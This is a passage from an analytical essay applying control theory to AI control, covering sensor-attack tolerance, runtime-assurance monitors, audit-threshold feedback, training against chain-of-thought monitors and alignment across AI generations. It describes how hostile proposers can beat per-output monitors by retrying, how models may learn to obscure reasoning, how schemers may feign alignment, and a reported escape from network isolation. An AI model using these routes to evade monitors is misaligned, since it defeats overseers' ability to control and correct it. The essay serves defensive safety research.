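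The number is 2q because the engineer has to rule out rival explanations. Suppose two different states could each explain the readings if she assumed that at most q sensors were corrupted. Between them, the two explanations treat at most 2q sensors as corrupted, and the readings from all the other sensors fit both states. But if those other sensors are enough to make the system observable, their readings can fit only one state. When q is zero, the condition reduces to ordinary observability.

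*Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) notes that recovery is impossible once half or more of the sensors are corrupted. Fawzi and colleagues show that almost all linear systems can tolerate any number of corrupted sensors below half.

How many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate also depends on how the plant moves, as it did for the sensor that reads the sum of two quantities. Suppose there are three sensors, and each reads a different mixture of the two quantities. If both quantities are constant, no single sensor's readings determine the pair, so the system can't tolerate even one corrupted sensor. If the first quantity instead halves at every step, two readings from any one sensor determine the pair, and the system tolerates one corrupted sensor. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if a plant is controllable, engineers can choose a local feedback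 rule that makes it tolerate as many corrupted sensors as any plant with that number of sensors could.

Even when the readings determine the state, computing it can be hard. The engineer could search for the smallest set of compromised sensors that explains the readings, but this can take too long when there are many sensors. A faster method finds the state that minimises the total size of the discrepancies with the readings. For several thermometers in one room, this gives the median, which is 20 for the readings 20, 20 and 35. The average would be 25, and the compromised thermometer could shift it by any amount. For more complicated systems, the faster method may tolerate fewer compromised sensors than the exhaustive search.

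*Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) extends the condition to corrupted actuators, the parts that carry out the controller's commands. This is closer to the case of a hostile controller. The engineer must now be able to work out the state without knowing all the inputs. If she can, she can also identify the attack, although this doesn't undo what the actuator has already done.

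A developer might apply the theorem to a panel of AI reviewers by treating each reviewer as a sensor. A panel of five would then tolerate two corrupted reviewers, but the developer would have to justify assuming that no more than two are corrupted. Researchers in AI control often assume that all copies of a model follow one coordinated plan, in which case a panel of five copies contains either no schemers or five. A panel of five different models is more promising, though nobody has a good way to establish the maximum number that are scheming.

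The theorem also assumes that uncompromised sensors are exactly right, but several honest reviewers can miss the same backdoor. Some versions of the theorem allow for small, bounded sensor errors, but they don't cover an error as large as a missed backdoor.

### A guarantee for any proposer

Runtime assurance limits the opponent by forcing all its actions through a monitor. In a draft preprint from September 2026, Wan and colleagues ask when this gives a guarantee that holds regardless of what proposes the actions, whether a language model, an older program or an attacker.

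A monitor that tests proposals one at a time doesn't give such a guarantee, because the proposer can try again. If the monitor wrongly admits 5 per cent of harmful proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that it admits at least one is 40 per cent over ten tries and 92 per cent over fifty.

| Harmful proposals | Errors always coincide | Errors are independent | Errors never coincide |
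|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

This can happen even when the proposer isn't hostile, because many ordinary systems generate several candidate actions and use the first one that passes. To keep the total risk over fifty proposals to 5 per cent without knowing how the errors are related, a developer would need a monitor that admits only 0.1 per cent of harmful proposals.

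Wan and colleagues propose judging the monitor by the whole set of actions it permits before each decision. The monitor fails if any action in the set is unsafe in the current state, whether or not the proposer picks it. They prove that, for a single decision, the risk from the worst possible proposer is exactly the probability that the monitor fails. This is because a proposer that knows everything about the plant will find an unsafe action if the set contains one, and otherwise every permitted action is safe.

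Suppose a monitor gives an agent a list of 100 folders that it may delete, and each folder has an independent 1 per cent chance of being one that somebody needs. An agent that picks a folder at random has a 1 per cent chance of doing harm. A hostile agent that is given the same list and knows which folders people need can do harm whenever the list contains at least one of them, and the probability of that is 63 per cent. A low accident rate is therefore weak evidence of how well a monitor would work against an adversary.

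For a series of T decisions, the probability of a violation is at most

a₁ + a₂ + … + a_T + η,

where each a is the probability that the monitor's set is unsound at that step, and η is the remaining risk in the design, including the fallback. With 1,000 decisions, a failure probability of one in 100,000 at each step, and a design risk of 0.1 per cent, the total is at most 1.1 per cent. This holds for every proposer, even one that can see the plant's true state and the monitor's set, and even if somebody replaces the proposer halfway through. A poor proposer makes the system less useful, because the fallback has to take over more often, but it doesn't make the system less safe.

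The result has three conditions:

- The whole permitted set is sound, up to the stated probability.
- Engineers have certified a fallback for when the proposer offers nothing in the set.
- No action reaches the plant without passing the gate.

Wan and colleagues recommend against using probabilities in the gate itself. The monitor should estimate which states the plant might be in and admit only actions that are safe in all of them. If a thermometer is accurate to half a degree and reads 3 degrees, the monitor admits only actions that would be safe at every temperature from 2.5 to 3.5 degrees. The only statistical risk at run time is that the true state lies outside the estimated set.

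Such a monitor can still be useless if it can't distinguish a harmless situation from a harmful one. The limit that applied to the agent with the backup folder, α + β + δ ≥ 1, applies here too. To keep both wrongful admissions (α) and wrongful refusals (β) at 5 per cent, δ, which measures how well the evidence distinguishes the two situations, must be at least 0.9. More observations can raise δ, but only if the situations produce at least slightly different evidence.

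Developers can work around the limit without resolving the uncertainty. They can change the design so that the dangerous situation never arises, for example by keeping essential backups on a disk the agent can't reach. They can allow only actions that are safe either way, such as copying the folder elsewhere before deleting it. Or they can hand the decision to the fallback, which might be a person who knows what the folder is for.

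The uncertainty here is about the plant rather than the model's motives. If an honest model and a scheming one propose deleting the same folder, the monitor has to determine whether anybody uses the folder, which it can do without telling the models apart. This agrees with Redwood Research's preference for evidence about what a model can do.

### Monitors with corrupted inputs

The guarantee also requires the monitor to have good information about the plant, and an adversary may be able to interfere with that information. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) connects this problem to secure state estimation. Al-Eryani studies mobile phone networks, where a learned controller adjusts the load on each cell and a monitor can switch to a verified fallback. Some of the monitor's measurements come from handsets, which an adversary can own.

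This monitor leaves the learned controller running while the network is well within its safe region, and switches away from it only when the state leaves that region. Al-Eryani proves that such a monitor can guarantee safety with up to q corrupted measurement channels if and only if the network is 2q-sparse observable. The proof assumes a linear network without measurement noise or delay, and a learned controller with enough influence to reach the states that the monitor can't observe. With noise, the condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient.

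The monitor doesn't need the full state, only enough information to determine whether the plant is safe. Suppose two constant quantities are safe as long as their sum stays below 12, and three sensors each read the sum. The monitor can't distinguish 3 and 7 from 6 and 4, but both pairs add up to 10, which is safe. It can recover the sum even if one sensor is corrupted. In Al-Eryani's six-cell test network, the number of corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate rose from one to two when safety depended on a single cell, and to three when it depended on the total load.

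If the condition fails, a more cautious monitor can still keep the plant safe. For example, if two thermometers read 20 and 35, it can act on the more dangerous reading and switch to the fallback. This reduces availability, because an adversary who can create such uncertainty can also decide when the fallback takes over. That may be acceptable for a factory or a phone network, but a coding agent that spends most of its time in the fallback does little work for its developer, even though the system is safe.

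Al-Eryani applies the same reasoning to monitors that read only the messages agents send and check whether each agent's reports are consistent with the others'. Such a monitor cannot tolerate even one corrupted channel. In a simulation with five agents, one such monitor easily caught an agent that was wrong. It missed a case in which every agent honestly reported what it inferred from its measurements and the reports remained consistent, but the plant became unsafe.

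The result depends on the adversary being able to reach every message. If some agents had measurements that the adversary could not influence, the monitor could check the other agents against them. Al-Eryani therefore advises giving the monitor measurements from a source the adversary cannot reach. The paper is a preprint, and its numbers come from simulations and simplified models.

The text that a monitor of AI agents reads can be an action or a report, and the difference matters. When an untrusted model submits a change to a program, the change is the action, and the monitor can examine it directly. When the model writes that all the tests have passed, that statement is a report about the plant. The developer can avoid relying on the report by having separate software run the tests and send the results to the monitor.

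### Which conditions an AI deployment meets

The refund agent could meet all the conditions that Wan and colleagues set. If the developer has decided that losing £500 a day is acceptable, so is every refund within the caps, even one that a hostile agent chooses. The fallback is to issue no refund and pass the request to a member of staff. The payment software counts refunds from its own ledger, so it doesn't rely on the agent's reports. The developer still has to make sure that the agent can't move money by another route.

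A coding agent is much harder to fit into the theorem because nobody can list all the safe changes to a large program. Trusted monitoring is the one-at-a-time testing that Wan and colleagues warn about. It is also weak because the untrusted model writes the text that the trusted model rates, so the guarantee can hold only if the trusted model is reliable for every text the untrusted model could write.

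Wan and colleagues allow a monitor to use what the proposer supplies. The monitor may let the proposer's suggestions narrow a set of actions it has already certified, because removing actions from a sound set leaves it sound. But it may not skip a check because the proposer reports high confidence, since a hostile proposer would always do so.

As with Gu and Zhu's supervisor, a developer can still guarantee where a coding agent's changes go, for example by confining them to one directory, but not what they contain.

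The fallback needs its own certificate. Discarding a proposed change is usually easy to certify, because it leaves the program as it was. Using a trusted model's work is harder to certify, since that model can make mistakes even if it isn't scheming. The theorem covers a mistake in the fallback only if the developer has included the probability of that mistake in η.

Agents also tend to have several ways of acting, such as a command line, a browser and an email account. Wan and colleagues' proof assumes one gate on the path to the plant. They say the calculation would have to change for several gates on different channels, because the information available to each gate can depend on what the others have done. Routing every tool call through the same software would restore the single gate.

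The requirement that nothing bypasses the gate may be the hardest to meet. If a hostile model has a 1 per cent chance of acting without passing the gate, the risk is at least 1 per cent, however accurate the gate is. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation that July, models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

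In the braking example, improving the pedal program doesn't make it better able to bypass the brakes, as long as engineers have kept the two physically separate. But AI models are usually isolated by software, and a more capable model may find flaws in that software that its predecessor could not. The theorem therefore lets a developer replace the model without repeating the argument about the gate, but only if she tests the isolation again.

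## Whether AI control contains a feedback loop

A gate can limit what a hostile model does without anyone correcting a mistake, whereas control theory relies mainly on correction. People use "feedback" for several arrangements around AI models that correct different things, or nothing. A monitor may check each output once and move on to the next. Developers may adjust their safeguards when audits reveal problems, or train the model on what the monitor finds.

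### A gate that checks each output once

In the simplest form of trusted monitoring, software blocks any output that the trusted model rates above a threshold. It applies the same rule to every output, regardless of what happened to earlier ones. This process contains no feedback, because the trusted model rates each output before it takes effect.

A gate of this kind is like the cooling unit that doesn't use the thermometer. It can't overshoot, because its actions never affect what it does next. But if a new model's harmful outputs are harder to recognise, and the monitor misses 20 per cent of them instead of 5, the gate keeps operating as before, just as the cooling unit did when the machines gave off more heat.

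The braking monitor looks similar but contains feedback, because the speed and gap it measures depend on earlier pedal inputs. A monitor that examined the current state of a codebase before each change would also close a feedback loop, but one that reads only the proposed text does not.

Other feedback loops can form around a gate. An agent that receives an error message and tries something else is using feedback, though the agent is the one making the corrections. A developer who catches a model attempting subversion and shuts it down is also using feedback, but corrects it only once, so the engineer's question of whether repeated corrections settle down doesn't arise.

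### Adjusting the safeguards from audit results

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes a policy of studying how AI systems behave in real use and continuously refining the safeguards. One of these safeguards is a monitor that reads a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning steps the model writes out as it works. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, the monitor for OpenAI's internal coding agents reviews each session within 30 minutes after it ends and sends suspicious cases to people. The agent has already acted by then, so the review mainly informs what people do next.

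Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 outputs a day and its staff can audit 100. A trusted model gives each output a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold, and staff audit every flagged output. They raise the threshold when the model flags more than 100 outputs a day and lower it when the model flags fewer. This is a feedback loop in which the threshold is the input, the number of flagged outputs is the measurement, and 100 is the target.

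Suppose that ten of the day's outputs are harmful, and that the monitor ranks six of them among the 100 most suspicious. The auditors find those six and miss the other four. The loop has still done its job, because it measures and regulates only the auditors' workload, which is exactly on target. The workload would also be on target if the monitor had ranked all ten harmful outputs in the top 100, or none of them.

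A controller that aims at a fixed audit workload can respond in the wrong direction when suspicious behaviour increases. If the company switches to a new model and 300 outputs a day score above the old threshold, staff raise the threshold until only 100 do. Each day they then leave unread 200 outputs that they would have audited under the old threshold.

The threshold contains some of the missing information. When the server room's controller used integral action, the cooling grew until it matched the heat, so an engineer could read the size of the disturbance from the cooling unit's setting. Similarly, a threshold that keeps climbing is evidence that the outputs have become more suspicious, and staff could treat it as an alarm instead of a routine adjustment.

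But the threshold provides no information about harmful outputs that the monitor scores as harmless. To find those, staff would have to sample outputs that the monitor had passed. If they audited ten of the 9,900 at random each day, they would find one of the four harmful ones about once every 250 days. A better rule for moving the threshold would not help, because the measurement doesn't contain the information the rule would need.

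### What delay costs

This loop is useful to a control theorist because somebody can write down its equation. Let x(t) be the number of flagged outputs above the target on day t. Staff move the threshold far enough to remove a fraction k of the deviation, so

x(t+1) = x(t) − kx(t).

Each day multiplies the deviation by 1 − k. The loop is stable if k is between 0 and 2, and k = 1 removes the whole deviation in a day.

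Suppose instead that the audit results, including the number of flagged outputs, arrive a day late. Staff then correct yesterday's deviation, and the equation becomes

x(t+1) = x(t) − kx(t−1).

This loop is stable only if k is between 0 and 1. To see why, try a solution of the form x(t) = λᵗ, which gives

λ² − λ + k = 0.

The solutions die away if both roots have size less than 1. If k is above ¼, the roots are complex conjugates whose product is k, so each has size √k. The workload then swings above and below the target, and the swings shrink only if k is below 1. If k is between 0 and ¼, both roots are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the deviation dies away without swinging.

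The table follows a workload that was on target until day 0, when it jumped to 20 above.

| Day | k = 1, no delay | k = 0.25, one day late | k = 1, one day late | k = 1.5, one day late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 15 | 0 | −10 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | −20 | −40 |
| 4 | 0 | 6.3 | −20 | −25 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 | 35 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.2 | 20 | 72.5 |

A gain of 1 is ideal when the results are prompt, but with a day's delay it makes the workload swing forever in a six-day cycle. On day 2 the workload is back on target, but staff are still looking at day 1's excess, so they raise the threshold again. A gain of k = 0.25 shrinks the deviation fastest in the long run, eventually cutting it roughly in half each day.

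Longer delays are worse. If the results are m days late, the loop is stable only if

0 < k < 2cos(mπ / (2m + 1)).

*The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0* (Matsunaga, 1999) credits this result to Levin and others and to Kuruklis. *Stability of a Delay Difference System* (Kipnis and Komissarova, 2006) gives an equivalent formula and traces it to a 1976 note by Levin and May in a journal of population biology. The upper limit on k is 0.62 for a delay of two days and 0.21 for a delay of a week.

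The result applies to AI control because it requires an equation for the workload, not for the model's behaviour. Staff can measure how many flags disappear when they move the threshold, but they should leave room for error. If they aim for k = 0.6 and each adjustment removes twice as many flags as expected, the true gain is 1.2. The loop would still settle if results arrived promptly, but not if they arrived a day late.

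How much a delay matters also depends on how fast the loop runs. A thirty-minute delay matters little when people change a threshold once a day, but a lot when an agent could delete a database in a moment.

### Training on what the monitor finds

A developer can also use the monitor's findings to change the model, for example through reinforcement learning that penalises outputs the monitor rates as suspicious. This closes a feedback loop around the model itself. The 2026 edition of the *Singapore Consensus* warns that using monitor outputs as an optimisation signal can make the monitors less reliable. It adds that models under pressure to improve how their reasoning looks may learn to obscure it in misleading ways.

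The audit example shows how this could happen. Let x be the number of harmful outputs a day and c the share of them that the monitor catches. The developer sees only

y = cx.

Suppose the model at first produces ten harmful outputs a day (x = 10) and the monitor catches 60 per cent of them (c = 0.6), so the developer sees six (y = 6). After some training, the developer sees three. The model may now produce five a day, with the monitor still catching 60 per cent, or it may still produce ten, with the monitor catching only 30 per cent. The training rewards both changes equally, because both halve the number that the developer sees.

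In the standard equation for a sensor, y = Cx, C is fixed, so the controller can change the reading y only by changing the state x. The equation doesn't cover the training loop, where the controller's action can also change C. A thermometer directly in a cooling unit's airstream has a similar fault, since the unit can lower the reading while the rest of the room stays hot.

Control engineers can often correct such a thermometer by subtracting the airstream's effect, if they know how much it lowers the reading. They also have methods for noisy sensors and, as Fawzi and colleagues showed, for a limited number of corrupted ones. None of these methods fits the training loop well. Nobody knows in advance how a round of training will change c, and the error isn't random, because training favours any change that lowers the reading. Nor has anyone tampered with the monitor, which may be exactly the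 same software as before, although the model it reads has changed.

Some evidence so far is reassuring about the size of the problem. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceptive. It reports that reinforcement learning at the scale of current frontier models doesn't appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully, and that models which think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. A developer can also get comparable capability and better monitorability by running a smaller model with more reasoning, though this takes more computing power. In control theory's terms, the extra computation gives the developer a better sensor. But the finding about training concerns reinforcement learning in general, and rewarding a model for a monitor's verdict puts more direct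 pressure on what the monitor reads.

OpenAI has come closer to that case by accident. In some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models, the language models that scored the work also had access to the chain of thought, and their scores fed into the reward. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and mostly agrees with the company's analysis. The accident seems to have done little harm, which suggests that the damage isn't automatic, but one case doesn't show that deliberate, sustained training against a monitor would be safe.

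A developer who wants to train on a monitor's findings could keep a different monitor out of the training and use it only to measure the result. If the reading from the monitor used in training falls from 6 to 3 while the other monitor's reading stays level, training has probably changed c but not x. This check is weaker if both monitors have the same blind spots, since the model could then become harder for both to read.

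### An AI agent as the controller

In the training loop, the model is the plant. Eslami and Yu instead make the AI part of the controller for a physical system such as a vehicle. They define *agency* as authority to change the controller while it is running, and distinguish it from autonomy. An autopilot that follows a fixed rule without human help is autonomous but has no agency. They describe five levels of agency, each including the powers of the levels below it.

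| Level | What the agent may change during operation |
|---|---|
| 1 | nothing |
| 2 | the controller's settings and the agent's own memory |
| 3 | which tool or ready-made controller is in use |
| 4 | how the components connect |
| 5 | the goals and the design of the controller |

Engineers already know how to keep a system stable when its settings drift slowly, when it switches between controllers, or when its measurements are late. Eslami and Yu study what happens when an agent causes all of these at once. In the version that they simulate, their condition for stability is

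γ − Lρ − βτ − (ln ν)/T > 0.

Here γ measures how quickly deviations die away when the agent changes nothing. The agent adapts the settings at rate ρ, its decisions are late by τ, and it waits an average of T between switching controllers. L, β and ν describe how sensitive the system is to each of these. Eslami and Yu call γ a stability budget, and adaptation, delay and switching each use up part of it. An agent that takes longer to reason therefore has to switch less often.

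In the stable simulation, γ is 0.609, and subtracting the three terms of 0.120, 0.075 and 0.197 leaves 0.217. In the unstable simulation, the agent adapts and switches much faster and reacts later, and the three terms together exceed γ by 4.662.

This figure for γ is too high. Eslami and Yu take it from the matrix for the slower of the plant's two modes, but the plant also has a term that depends on its delayed state. With that term included and the delay set to zero, deviations in this mode decay at a rate of only about 0.10. The theorem uses the square of the deviation, which decays twice as fast, so γ can be at most about 0.20, less than the 0.39 total of the three terms it must exceed. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the simulated system will settle. The system did settle in the simulation, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

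The idea of a shared budget is still valid despite this error, and it would be useful wherever an AI agent adjusts a physical controller. It is harder to apply to a language model, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be difficult to verify for such a model. They consider only one agent and assume that what people tell it is unambiguous. The disturbances they model come from outside the system and are unrelated to the agent's aims.

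Scheming is missing from the model for the same reason. The theorem assumes that the agent's rates of change stay within stated limits, and a hostile agent would stay within them only if something outside it enforced them. Separate software could enforce some of the limits, for instance by refusing to let the agent switch controllers more than once every four seconds. Even then, the theorem would show only that the system settles. An agent at level 5 can change the goal, so the system could settle on a bad one.

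### Feedback across generations of AI

A much slower loop would have one step for each new generation of AI. *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) proposes such a loop for recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve themselves or build more capable successors. The essay compares this to sending a rocket to Mars. If nobody could steer it after launch, a tiny error in its angle would make it miss by millions of kilometres, and physicists might conclude that the journey was impossible. Real rockets arrive because they measure their course and correct it. The essay argues that some pessimism about alignment similarly overlooks the possibility of correction, and assumes that developers have to get an AI's values exactly right before self-improvement begins.

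In the proposal, the sensors are evaluations, red-teaming and interpretability tools, and the actuators are methods such as fine-tuning and editing a model's internals. After each round, developers would pause, look for misalignment and correct it before the next round. Pausing is a good answer to the problem of delay because a developer can wait for the test results before starting the next generation. The staff who set the audit threshold don't have that option, since they can't stop the next day's outputs from arriving.

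A small calculation with invented numbers shows both the strength of the argument and its main weakness. Suppose each generation makes any fault in its predecessor's values half as large again. Suppose also that developers can measure a share c of the fault, and that retraining removes 0.9 times what they measure. The fault in generation n then follows

e(n+1) = (1.5 − 0.9c)e(n).

If the tests measure the whole fault, the multiplier is 0.6 and less than 1 per cent of the fault is left after ten generations, so the values didn't have to be exactly right at the start. If the tests measure half of the fault, the multiplier is 1.05 and the fault slowly grows. If the tests can't detect the fault at all, it becomes 58 times as large in the same period.

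According to the essay, the sensors have to cover most of the ways in which a model's values could go wrong. Observability is in theory almost total, since developers can read every weight and activation, but the essay says that achieving it in practice will probably take major advances in interpretability. The target is also hard to specify, because an engineer can state the desired temperature of a room as a number, but nobody has a comparable measure of how far a model's values are from good ones. With such a measure, developers could train directly towards the target and would not need many of control theory's methods for difficult, slow-moving systems.

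The essay is more optimistic about the controller. It argues that because thermostats regulate rooms whose airflow would be very hard to simulate, fairly simple systems might control superintelligent ones. Ashby's Law, which the 2025 *Singapore Consensus* cites, suggests the opposite. The comparison also relies on a modest assumption, stated in the essay, that turning the dial further left moves the system further left. Training against a monitor can break this assumption, because training harder to improve the monitor's reading may only make the model better at looking harmless.

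The proposal also needs a good starting point. It recommends a well-aligned model that accepts correction, arguing that such a model would help preserve its own alignment, or at least not work against the controller. It suggests that some current models, such as Claude, may already be good enough. AI control is meant for the case where this is wrong. A model might have bad goals from the beginning and cooperate only because it is still too weak to gain by resisting. Its test results would look like those of an aligned model, so the loop would measure no error and make no correction.
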